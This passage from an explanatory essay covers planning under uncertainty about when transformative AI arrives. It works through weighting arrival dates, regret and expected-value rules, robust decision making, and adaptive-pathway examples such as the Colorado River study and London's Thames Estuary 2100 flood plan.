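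These break-even figures leave out probability, as the note acknowledges. If 2035 is two and a half times as likely as 2027, then 2027 deserves more weight only if the risk reduction in 2027 is more than 3.2 times as large as in 2035 on Taylor's estimates, or 3.9 times on MacAskill's.

Taylor's values are three to five times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because he doubts that people in power will have good enough values. The difference matters a great deal to someone choosing between AI and malaria, but it hardly affects the choice between dates, because a factor common to all three cancels out. With MacAskill's values, the weights in the example are 25%, 63% and 12%. Taylor's four figures for 2045 in the table multiply to 0.157, and rounding cannot explain the published 0.14. Using 0.157 would raise the weight of 2045 only from 10% to 11%.

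The value is lower in 2027 mainly because a small group could seize power during a sudden transition, and in 2045 mainly because of the influence of authoritarian governments. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining a decisive lead over all rivals at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and gives such a lead an even chance of ending in extreme concentration of power. A planner who disagrees with Taylor about Chinese politics two decades from now should change these numbers before using the result.

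Taylor calls most of her probabilities "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of his figures for reflection and bargaining. Both had thought later dates would probably come out best. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given the highest value to the earliest date. They consider the idea of including V more important than their numbers for it. In the example, swapping the values for 2027 and 2035 changes the weights to 39%, 51% and 10%. The order stays the same because the probabilities differ more than the values do, so the foundation would probably gain more from working on the probabilities than on the values.

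### The same question in 2014 and 2015

When researchers first discussed this question, most expected human-level AI to be decades away. In July 2014, Ord wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that a survey of experts had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's entire future.) He thought specific research done in 2014 could well have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later because of what he called nearsightedness, meaning that researchers might pick the wrong problem or do what others would have done anyway.

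Recruiting people, gaining skills and choosing a better direction are worth more when done early, because the benefits have longer to build up. Ord thought doing such work early could plausibly make it worth ten times as much. He recommended concentrating on it for a decade and leaving most specialist research until afterwards, except where each stage of the research depends on the one before. This is still reasonable advice for someone preparing for AI to arrive in 2045, but if it arrives in 2028, a student who joins the field now will hardly have finished training.

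Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that only people working now can prepare for an early date, whereas many others will have a chance to prepare for a late one. If returns are logarithmic, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total resources the problem will have received by the time anyone needs the solution. He compared work for AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians:

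0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The 0.22 is the probability of "soon" divided by the probability of "later". The 1.5 reflects how much easier it is to see what will be useful soon, and the 10 is how many times more resources the later problem will receive in total. On these figures, extra research on the early problem was about three times as valuable, although early arrival was much less likely.

In his other model, work attracts more work. Someone who adds 1% to the work done so far on a problem also adds 1% to the total done by the deadline, whenever it comes. The comparison therefore depends on how much work people have already done, not on future resources. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the later problem. The calculation is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Together, the models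 favour direct research for early dates and recruitment for late ones.

The inputs are weak, since only five to eight people estimated each ratio. With the lowest estimate of each, the first calculation gives about an eighth instead of 3.3, and with the highest it gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt saw only weak support for shifting effort towards early arrival. The probabilities given to early arrival have also risen a lot since then. His "soon" ended in 2035, and the median estimate among his colleagues was that "soon" was less than a quarter as likely as "later". The foundation in the example puts 70% of its probability on 2027 and 2035.

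### Hedging towards early arrival

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recommends putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world will be least prepared then. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more of this. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on an early date, although he admits it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

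The weight formula already contains a hedge of this kind. In the example, 2027 has 20% of the probability and 29% of the weight. A planner who wants to hedge more needs another reason, such as being willing to accept a worse average result to avoid the worst outcome.

A common reply to Ord is that specialists should concentrate on early dates anyway, because their work carries over well if AI comes late. A research team assembled for 2027 can turn to other problems in 2028. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from a plan for early AI to a plan for late AI is easier than the reverse, because a late date leaves time to switch. He makes an exception for slow work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

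In the example, suppose a project aimed at 2035 would not be ready by 2027. A project that cuts the risk by 1.5 points in 2027 would do as much good overall as the 2035 project if it also cut the risk by 0.53 points in 2035, slightly more than half of the 2035 project's reduction. Safety research might well carry over that much of its benefit. An emergency campaign built around the current American president probably wouldn't, and it could do harm later by discrediting the people who ran it.

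Delaney suggests aiming at roughly the 30th-percentile date, meaning the date by which a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. The rule is easy to remember, but it doesn't settle the dispute about timing, because the date falls around the start of 2029 on Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution and in the 2040s on the Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates.

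He also explains why people with the same timelines may reasonably prepare for different dates. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall may concentrate on unusually early arrivals because they expect most of the danger there, while someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain may concentrate on late arrival because they expect the few good outcomes to come then.

Both views make sense if a given effort reduces the odds of disaster by the same proportion in every scenario. Cutting the odds by a tenth reduces a 50% risk by 2.6 percentage points, but a 5% or 95% risk by only about half a point. The same effort therefore achieves more as the risk rises to about 50% and less as it rises further, so an early scenario that is almost hopeless deserves less effort than its danger suggests.

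### Does under-preparing cost more than over-preparing?

Officials often hear the simpler argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems may be in use without safeguards, and governments will have to improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that started in the 2020s has paid early for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring that it can use anyway.

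However, money spent on a speculative scenario can't be spent on present problems. Badly designed regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and prevent people from using AI for defence. Sarma and colleagues point out that these harms are easy to underrate because they are diffuse and slow to appear. A failure to prepare is easier to see than the inventions that researchers never pursued.

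The break-even probability shows what this argument can establish. If U is the loss from being unprepared when AI comes early, and O the loss from having prepared when it doesn't, preparing is the better choice at any probability above

O / (O + U)

If U is ten times O, the threshold is 9%. This asymmetry makes it worth acting on a fairly small probability, but not on one below the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the measure. Suppose that a government testing team and a strict licensing law would each prevent 500 million in losses if AI came early. If AI came late, the team would waste only 10 million, since most of its work would still be useful, while the law would cost 400 million in lost competition and research. With these invented figures, the team is worth having if the probability of early AI is above 2%, but the law only if it is above 44%.

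The argument is therefore strong for measures that are cheap or useful anyway, but weak for restrictions that help only if AI comes soon. Sarma and colleagues take a similar position. They would build technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems regardless of when AI comes, and they want policies that depend on a particular timeline to state that assumption and include a way to reassess it.

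### How weights go wrong

People often raise a probability because the stakes are high. Ord observes that those who worry about AI talk about the next few years because early arrival would matter so much, while more cautious people talk about later years because those are likelier. Both groups can be right, but a listener may mistake the first group's emphasis for a forecast. If the foundation moves 15 points of probability from 2035 to 2027 "to be on the safe side", the weight of 2027 rises from 29% to 49%. It may then use the inflated probability for decisions with different stakes, such as whether to sign a ten-year lease. Having one group estimate the probabilities and another the stakes makes such inflation less likely.

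Planners can also count the stakes twice, even when they estimate the probabilities honestly. The danger of early arrival is already one reason the foundation expects to cut the risk by more in 2027 than in 2035. If someone then doubles the weight of the 2027 scenario because it is the most dangerous, that scenario rises to 45% without any new information. Adding an extra hedge for the same reason also counts the danger twice.

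The hardest case is a tiny probability of a vast outcome. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. As with the break-even test, a scenario with stakes that large can outweigh the other scenarios even if nobody can estimate its probability reliably. Whether the stakes are that large depends on the model. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, gives a simple model in which the value of reducing the risk is large but not overwhelming, and uses it to show which assumptions would make that value vast.

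An unlikely scenario can still be worth planning for. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that people vote and campaign for policies with little chance of passing, and that nobody would think it strange to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if it paid out more than it took in. Unlike the odds of a lottery, however, the odds of an unprecedented disaster are unknown.

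The size of humanity's future doesn't affect the comparison between 2027, 2035 and 2045, because the same future is at stake on each date. It becomes a problem when somebody adds a scenario that gets attention mainly because so much is at stake. The planner can test such a scenario by multiplying and dividing its probability by ten. If it started with half the total weight, its share would range from 9% to 91%, which is too wide a range to base a budget on. The planner can then set aside a small fixed sum for the scenario and spend part of it on finding out whether the disaster it describes is possible.

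## Testing plans against the scenarios

Once planners have a set of scenarios, they can test every plan against every scenario. They usually do this in a table with a row for each plan, a column for each scenario, and an estimate in each cell of how much good the plan would do.

The foundation that wants to prevent an AI takeover might compare how well three plans would work if AI arrived in 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the sprint, it spends nearly all its money within a year on testing today's models and advising current officials. In the long build, it founds a research institute and trains students. In the mixed plan, it does some of each. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

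| Plan | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Long build | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The sprint does badly at later dates because the money has been spent and the advice is about models nobody uses any more. The long build achieves little by 2027 but keeps growing. Ord gives an example in his Forethought essay. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined.

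People who agree about the dates may still score the same plan differently. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against innovation differently. People also tend to score their own plans generously, so someone else should do the scoring.

### Comparing the rules of choice

A cautious planner might choose the plan with the best worst result. Another might choose the plan with the lowest maximum regret. In 2045 the best plan scores 12 and the sprint scores 2, so the sprint's regret there is 10, its largest at any date. A planner who accepts probabilities for the three dates can find a plan's expected value by multiplying its score at each date by that date's probability and adding the results. These should be plain probabilities, not the weights for dividing a budget, because the scores already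 include how much effort can achieve at each date.

| Plan | Worst result | Maximum regret | Expected value at 30%, 40%, 30% | Expected value at 60%, 30%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Long build | 1 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Mixed | 7 | 5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The long build has the highest expected value under the first set of probabilities, and the sprint has the highest under the second. The mixed plan's expected value is close to the highest in both cases, and it has the lowest maximum regret.

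If 2035 and 2045 are equally likely, the mixed plan also has the highest expected value when the probability of 2027 is between 37% and 57%. That covers most of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November for AI becoming better than top experts before 2028.

This depends on the mixed plan being better than a simple split. If the foundation put half its money into each of the other plans and got half the benefit of each, the scores would be 5.5, 6.5 and 7. The maximum regret would still be 5, but the expected value would always be the average of the other two plans' expected values, so it could never be the highest. The mixed plan does better in the table because the foundation funds only the most productive parts of each plan. A planner should check that this is realistic before relying on it.

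### How an extra plan can change the ranking

Suppose a trustee suggests investing all the money until 2040 and spending it then. This endowment plan would score 0 in the 2027 and 2035 scenarios and 18 in the 2045 scenario. It has the lowest expected value of any plan on the second set of probabilities and the second lowest on the first, where it beats the sprint by 5.4 to 5.2. Adding it still changes the other plans' regrets, because the best score for 2045 is now 18.

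| Plan | Maximum regret before | Maximum regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 16 |
| Long build | 9 | 9 |
| Mixed | 5 | 11 |
| Endowment | | 10 |

The long build now has the lowest maximum regret, although neither it nor the mixed plan has changed. A trustee who preferred the long build could have suggested the endowment just to get this result.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, three years after Leonard Savage described the rule. Defenders of the rule can rightly reply that if the endowment is a real possibility, the foundation gives up more by choosing the mixed plan than it thought, but that is no reason to change the order of two plans whose own results are the same as before.

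Planners can limit the problem by fixing the list of plans before anyone scores them and excluding any that nobody would carry out. They can also replace regret with a fixed standard. If the foundation requires a score of at least 5 at every date, only the mixed plan passes, and adding or removing other plans would not change its result.

### Ord's objection to minimising regret

In a 2026 Forethought essay, Ord objects to choosing plans that minimise regret instead of maximising impact. He admits he would regret writing his next book if AI overtook it, but that risk lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth. He thinks the fear of wasting several years puts people off slow projects that are still their best option.

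The formal rule has a similar fault because it doesn't take probability into account. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, and a slow one is worth 1.8 if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first, the slow project's expected value is 1.44, so it is the better choice. But its maximum regret is 1, compared with 0.8 for the quick project, so following the rule would mean choosing the quick project.

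Formal regret also counts missed opportunities, so it is fairer to slow work than the feeling Ord describes. If the slow project were worth 3, the quick one's maximum regret would be 2, and the rule would favour the slow one.

Ord also considers what a whole community does, and each organisation's regret can be a poor guide to that. Suppose that combining two kinds of work is inefficient, so the mixed plan is worth only 5 at every date. Its maximum regret is 7, still the lowest of the three original plans. If two foundations both follow the rule and choose the mixed plan, they achieve a total of 10 at every date. If one sprints and the other builds, they achieve 11, 13 and 14 at the three dates, so together they do better no matter when AI arrives, even though each has made a lopsided bet.

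### The reply from deep uncertainty

Maximising expected value requires probabilities, and under deep uncertainty the parties don't agree on any. The foundation could adopt one side's figures, but it would give up 2.9 points of expected value if it chose the long build and the second set of probabilities were right, or 2.3 if it chose the sprint and the first set were right. The mixed plan gives up at most 0.5, whichever set is right.

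This is a better use of regret than the original rule because it compares plans across the forecasts that informed people hold. A date that everyone considers very unlikely therefore has little influence.

Ord could answer that the foundation should average the two forecasts, since he advises holding a broad distribution. The average is 45%, 35% and 20%, which gives the sprint 6.3, the long build 6.0 and the mixed plan 7.0, so in this example Ord and his critics would recommend the same plan. They would disagree if the mixed plan were worth only 6 at every date. His critics would still choose it, because it would fall at most 1.5 points short of the best plan on either forecast, the smallest maximum shortfall of the three. Ord would choose the sprint, which would be slightly better on the averaged forecast, by 6.3 to 6.0.

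I think planners should normally choose the plan with the highest expected value over a broad distribution, and use regret as a check. A large regret shows which scenario to look at again, and often how to improve the plan. The case for deciding by regret or by the worst result is strongest when nobody can defend even rough probabilities, or when one bad result would end the organisation.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

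Three columns are enough to compare rules, but a plan can fail because of combinations that nobody wrote into a scenario. The method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed at RAND in 2003, known as robust decision making, searches for them in four steps:

1. Write down the plan, the uncertain factors, what counts as failure, and a model that connects them.
2. Run the plan through a large number of combinations of the uncertain factors.
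3. Look for a few simple conditions that most of the failures have in common. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, and run it again.

The labour minister's unemployment insurance reform can be tested by hand. She starts it at the beginning of 2027, and it takes five years. Suppose AI becomes able to do most office work at the start of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 or 2036. Mass dismissals follow 0, 2, 4 or 6 years later, and parliament delays the reform by 0 or 2 years. That makes 40 possible futures. The reform fails if the dismissals begin before it takes effect, which happens in nine of the 40.

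Most of the failures share two conditions: AI can do the work by 2030, and the dismissals follow within two years. Eight futures meet both conditions, and the reform fails in seven of those. Analysts judge such a description by two measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that the description captures, here 7 out of 9, or 78%.
- **Density** is the share of the futures fitting the description in which the plan fails, here 7 out of 8, or 88%.

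Improving one measure often worsens the other. If the minister narrows the first condition to AI that can do the work in 2028, her reform fails in all four remaining futures. Density rises to 100%, but coverage falls to 44%, so she would overlook more than half of the failures. A longer list of conditions can improve the figures but is harder to remember and use.

Because the reform's weakness is a fast start, she adds temporary payments through the existing tax system, which take two years to set up. This cuts the number of failures from nine to four, even allowing for a possible two-year delay to the payments in parliament. Three of the remaining four involve a delay in parliament, so the next repair is to get the law for the payments passed early, which matters more than refining the forecast for 2034.

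Nine failures in 40 futures do not mean a 23% chance of failure, because the minister chose the dates. Adding 2038 and 2040 would lower the share of failures without making the reform any safer. Density isn't a probability either. The minister needs to consider likelihood only after she has found the weak point. She can then use the break-even calculation again to work out how likely those conditions must be for a repair to be worth its cost.

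When there are thousands of futures, a computer searches for the conditions under which a plan fails. A common algorithm starts with the whole range of futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice in which failures are rare, until failures make up most of what is left. The analyst then chooses between a broad description of those conditions and a precise one.

### The Colorado River study

The best-known large application is on the Colorado River, which supplies water to tens of millions of people in seven American states and Mexico. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, and the seven states completed a study of water supply and demand up to 2060. A RAND team led by David Groves used robust decision making to find where existing arrangements would fail.

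The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures. Some flow sequences came from the measured record, and others from tree rings or climate models.

The upstream states have to let a certain amount of water through to the downstream states. Without new measures, they mostly failed to do so when the river's long-term average flow fell below 13.8 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged less than 11.2 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The average over the past century was about 15 million, so these conditions would mean the climate had clearly become drier.

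Lake Mead, the main reservoir downstream, was vulnerable under much milder conditions. It could fall below the critical level of 1,000 feet above sea level if the long-term average was under 15 million and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The states therefore didn't have to agree about climate change to see that the downstream supply needed attention.

The researchers then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, reuse and desalination. None of the packages prevented every failure. In the model, the authorities introduced a measure only when conditions on the river made it necessary. They had to start saving water in towns and on farms early in nearly every future, but needed some of the most expensive projects only in the dry ones.

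### Doing this without an accepted model

The states on the Colorado River disagreed about future rainfall and demand, but they shared a model of how water moves through the dams. For AI, Sarma and colleagues say nobody has a model with validated parameters that links what AI can do to how society changes.

Even the first step, estimating how much AI tools speed up work, is uncertain. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, possibly because they were still learning to use them. Other studies found gains, but uneven ones. Most of this research tested tools well behind the best available, so a planner who built any of these results into a model would be guessing how far they still apply.

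Running an AI plan through 20,000 futures on one disputed model would therefore look more thorough than it was, because all 20,000 would share the model's mistakes. The habit of starting from the plan and asking what would defeat it does carry over to AI. The minister's 40 futures needed only addition and a comparison of dates, and people with very different views of AI can check them.

A planner can also use several rough models instead of one. Sarma and colleagues describe four typical positions among experts:

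| Position | What its supporters expect | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current methods are enough, with AGI by the early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid change |
| Nearer paradigm shift | AGI needs some new ideas and comes between the mid-2030s and the 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
| Distant paradigm shift | Today's methods reach a limit, with AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern existing AI and avoid preparing too much |
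| Economic sceptic | Technical progress may be fast, but the economy changes slowly | Let labour policy react to events |

Every policy in the last column looks sensible on its own supporters' assumptions, so the useful test is to run it on somebody else's. If the scaling maximalists are right and employers adopt AI quickly, a labour policy that waits for dismissals before starting a five-year reform will leave workers without help for most of those five years. If the economic sceptics are right, urgent preparations for mass unemployment will use up money and political goodwill for years before anyone needs them. A planner should keep a failure in the analysis even if it appears under only one credible position.

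Sarma and colleagues also suggest assumption-based planning, another RAND method. Planners list everything a plan takes for granted, then ask what would happen if each assumption proved wrong. This needs no model, and a small team can do it in an afternoon. But people rarely list the assumptions they are least aware of, so the team should include somebody who dislikes the plan.

### What it is worth to keep options open

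The table of three plans assumes that the foundation never changes its plan. Suppose instead that it adopts the mixed plan but keeps its contracts short. If AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the foundation moves everything into the long build. It will have started later than a foundation that chose the long build now, so suppose the scores are 7, 8 and 10.

| Plan | Expected value at 30%, 40%, 30% | Expected value at 60%, 30%, 10% |
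|---|---|---|
| Best fixed plan | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Mixed plan without a switch | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Mixed plan with a switch in 2028 | 8.3 | 7.6 |

The flexible plan beats every fixed plan on both forecasts. The freedom to switch adds 1.3 points to the mixed plan on the first forecast and 0.6 on the second. The foundation should pay no more than that for it, for instance in higher rents on short leases. The plan doesn't require better forecasts, because by 2028 everyone will know whether AI arrived in 2027.

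A sprint followed by a switch could do better still. Ord writes in the Forethought essay that we don't know whether the race against AI timelines is a sprint or a marathon. The sprint's low scores of 4 and 2 are based on the assumption that it leaves the foundation with no money and exhausted staff. A foundation that kept back a third of its budget might be able to sprint for the first year and still continue afterwards.

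In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible choice when better information is coming. But the information has to arrive before the option runs out. Suppose a hospital can staff its call centre through a ten-year contract at 10 million a year, or pay 11 million a year for a contract it can leave after three years. If AI can do the work by then, the hospital can leave, and the remaining seven years will cost 3 million each.

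The fixed contract costs 100 million in total. The flexible one costs 54 million if AI is ready within three years and 110 million if it isn't, so it is cheaper on average when the chance of AI being ready by then is above 18%. But if AI becomes ready in year five, the hospital has paid extra for an exit it could not use. An exit in year five might have been worth more. The disagreement about dates is a reason to ask for several exits instead of one.

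Keeping options open is different from waiting, because a government that delays a measure with a long lead time keeps its money but loses the chance to have the measure ready early. Sarma and colleagues consider the ability to change objectives and respond to surprises particularly important when AI may come soon, and they warn that even sound investments won't be enough if they are inflexible. A plan that is meant to change with the evidence also needs agreed triggers, or the people running it will usually find a reason to carry on as before.

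### RAND's two kinds of investment

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on timing. They say governments should make "robust-across-scenarios" investments whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. AI companies can invest in safety research, and research funders in better forecasting and measurement. These investments build skills and institutions, so they don't depend on one design of AI.

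Other plans make sense only if AI arrives within a certain period. Imposing strict safety requirements in the near future makes sense only if AI will come soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it will come later.

American limits on exports of advanced chips to China show how much a policy's value can depend on when AI arrives. If it arrives soon, the limits may keep China behind at the decisive moment. But Ord argues in the Forethought essay that by 2035 China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response, and the limits may have helped it get ahead. He says the White House considered this when drafting the rules but was focused on shorter timelines. A policy like this needs a separate score for each arrival date, since a change in the date may turn a benefit into a harm.

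### Are any investments free of timing assumptions?

The investments on RAND's first list depend on timing too. If a government starts a testing team at the beginning of 2027 and the team takes 30 months to set up, it will be ready in mid-2029. The team would not help if AI arrived in 2027 or 2028, unless part of it could start work sooner. International forums and new research programmes often take even longer.

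Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time, and events would overtake most of their research agenda. They still recommend all of it, because building something unnecessary would be a far smaller mistake than neglecting something essential.

That is a good argument for starting, but it doesn't make the investments robust, which usually means doing acceptably well in most or all scenarios. A testing team that arrives too late does little good, even if it does little harm. A government that funded only these investments could believe it had prepared for every date while having nothing ready for the next two years.

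Even the advice to start depends on the forecast. Suppose the testing team costs 40 million over ten years and prevents 200 million in losses if AI arrives after the team is ready. The investment breaks even at a 20% chance that the team will be ready in time. Somebody who gives AI a 70% chance of arriving first should still fund the team, but somebody who puts that chance at 90% should spend the money on something quicker. Most published forecasts would support the investment.

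Late arrival causes other problems. Tests of AI go out of date quickly, as Sarma and colleagues show with MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when MMLU came out in 2020, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts. A set of tests written in 2027 would be useless by 2045 unless the team kept replacing it. At 4 million a year, the team would also have cost 72 million by then, and it would have had to survive several changes of government.

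The division is still useful if planners treat the first list as investments worth starting under a wide range of forecasts, then check what each would deliver by every date in the set. If an investment would deliver nothing by the earliest date, they can look for a part of it that works sooner. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend starting at once and giving priority to what governments can do quickly. The government that needs 30 months to build a full testing team could borrow a dozen engineers from universities in January and ask companies for voluntary access to their models. By the summer it would have a small team that could examine at least some of those models, two years before the permanent team is ready.

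## Choosing indicators and triggers so that the plan can change

A government that borrows a dozen engineers to test AI models will later have to decide whether to hire a hundred more. It could set a date for that decision, such as January 2029. If AI improves faster than expected, the date will be too late, and if progress stalls, the government may spend money unnecessarily. It could instead tie the decision to an event, such as the first AI model that can break into a company's network without human help. This requires an **indicator**, something observable that shows which scenario the world is moving towards, and a **trigger**, the indicator value at which the government has agreed to act or review the plan.

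One of the best-documented plans of this kind protects London from the sea.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which is in charge of flood defence in England, closes it when a storm threatens to push seawater up the estuary. The Barrier opened in the 1980s, and its designers expected it to give full protection until 2030. In 2002 the agency began planning what should come next. Its scientists eventually estimated that extreme water levels would most likely rise by 90 cm by 2100, but they could not rule out a rise of 2.7 metres. An earlier worst case was 4.2 metres.

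Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* explains that the team dealt with such a wide range by starting with the defences instead of the climate forecasts. The team looked for the water levels at which each part of the system would stop working. The walls and embankments had one limit, the Barrier another, and an improved Barrier a third. At about 5 metres it would become difficult to protect London in its present form at all.

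The team then put together four main packages of measures and worked out how large a rise each could handle. Improving the existing Barrier would be enough for about 2.3 metres. The 4.2-metre case would need a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships. All the packages could start with the same cheap step, raising the existing walls, and the agency could switch packages later, so it could begin work without choosing one.

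The agency has to choose at what the team called a decision point. Let H* be the rise at which the present defence stops being good enough, L the lead time of its replacement, and r the rate at which the sea rises. The decision falls due when the observed rise reaches

H* − r × L

Suppose the Thames Barrier can cope with another 40 cm of sea-level rise and a replacement takes 30 years (both figures are invented). At 3.6 mm a year, the average for 1990 to 2018 given in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the sea would rise by 11 cm before the replacement was ready. The agency would therefore have to start the replacement after a rise of 29 cm, about 80 years from now. At 10 mm a year, it would have to start after a rise of 10 cm, ten years from now, so a cautious planner sets the trigger using the fastest plausible rate.

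Reeder and Ranger call this approach "scenario neutral" because nobody has to agree on how likely each rise is. That is true of the decision points, but to recommend a package, the team compared costs and benefits at the most likely rate of rise, then checked how the comparison changed at other rates. The agency also had to pay for repairs to old defences to keep its options open. In its appraisal, the team found that the extra time was worth the expense.

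According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, how often the Barrier closes, and how many people live on the flood plain.

### The dates that the ten-year review moved

The first full review ended in 2023. The table combines the original deadlines with those in two Environment Agency publications, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

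| Action | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose what will follow the present Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream date moved mainly because the agency had adopted a higher projection of sea level rise and a higher estimate of present spring tides. Higher walls upstream allow the agency to leave the Barrier open on more high tides. It wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance.

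The deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor moved for a different reason. The agency still needs the successor by 2070, but it now allows 30 years for design, approval and construction instead of 20. It also increased the time for planning the downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. To finish those upgrades by 2040, it has to start planning by 2030 at the latest, even without counting construction time. With the original lead times, the agency would have started too late even if every sea-level reading had been correct. Planners should therefore review their lead times as regularly as their indicators.

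The review changed the dates but not the required wall heights. Keeping the heights fixed is a useful safeguard because it stops anyone from quietly lowering the standard when the work becomes expensive.

Sea level is of little use as an early indicator because today's readings are compatible with both the highest official projection and much milder ones. The agency says the measured rate is comparable to that highest projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. But for the projection to come true, the sea would have to rise by an average of about 13 mm a year after 2018, three and a half times as fast as before.

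The Barrier may also wear out before the sea level rises too high for it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*. Unnamed officials said that the gates were closing more often than planned, which wore them out and hindered repairs. This is a second-hand account, and the agency's published deadline is still 2070. If the report is right and a replacement takes 30 years, the agency has to choose by 2030 to be ready in 2060, and would have had to choose by 2020 to be ready in 2050.

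Closures were one of the ten indicators, but they vary so much from year to year that a trend is hard to see. The agency closed the Barrier five times or fewer in most years up to 2020, but 50 times in 2013–14. In 2021 it found no statistically significant increase in closures. A trigger of 50 closures in a single year would have caused a false alarm in 2014, while a long-run average takes years to show a real change.

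It is too early to call the plan a success, because its largest decision is up to 14 years away. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) cite a finding that very little research had evaluated how useful such plans are to their users.

### Pathways, and plans without a measurable threshold

In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues published a general version of the method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. In outline:

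1. State the objective and list the possible actions.
2. For each action, find the conditions under which it no longer meets the objective. Use the scenarios to estimate the earliest and latest dates for those conditions.
3. Draw a map, similar to a metro map, on which each line is an action and each station is a point where the planner can change to another.
4. Choose a route, and do whatever is needed now to keep the other routes open.
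5. Choose indicators and triggers, monitor them, and change lines when a trigger is reached.

The labour minister could begin on the map's "groundwork" line, which ends when more people lose their jobs each year than the existing retraining courses can take. She can then switch to the full retraining programme. That line also ends if AI takes the manual jobs for which people retrain, and only income support continues. Because the map shows that retraining may end, she has a reason to lease training centres instead of buying them.

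Keeping the other options open can be expensive. The Environment Agency has marked out areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres where a new barrier might go. Until it chooses an option, it needs land rights for all of them, in a part of England where demand for land is very high.

The method also depends on knowing the thresholds. Reeder and Ranger report that the Thames team struggled to find them for ecosystems. They advise assuming a threshold, testing it and adjusting the map. The team did this for land that could store flood water, and dropped flood storage after more detailed modelling. The 2023 review made it an option again because the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together. The problem is worse for AI because nobody knows what level of capability would cause office employment to fall.

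Planners who lack a threshold can use assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army and published in 1993. They list the plan's assumptions, then pick out those that could fail during its lifetime and whose failure would ruin it. For each, they write down a signpost (a sign that the assumption is failing), a shaping action that makes failure less likely, and a hedging action that prepares for failure.

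The minister's insurance reform depends on the assumption that employers will take several years to dismiss people after AI can do their work. If large firms announced cuts within months of adopting a new system, that would be a signpost that the assumption may be wrong. She could shape events by requiring longer notice for mass dismissals, and hedge by preparing the temporary payments through the tax system. But a signpost is less precise than a trigger, so people can argue for longer about whether it has appeared.

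### Which indicators are worth watching

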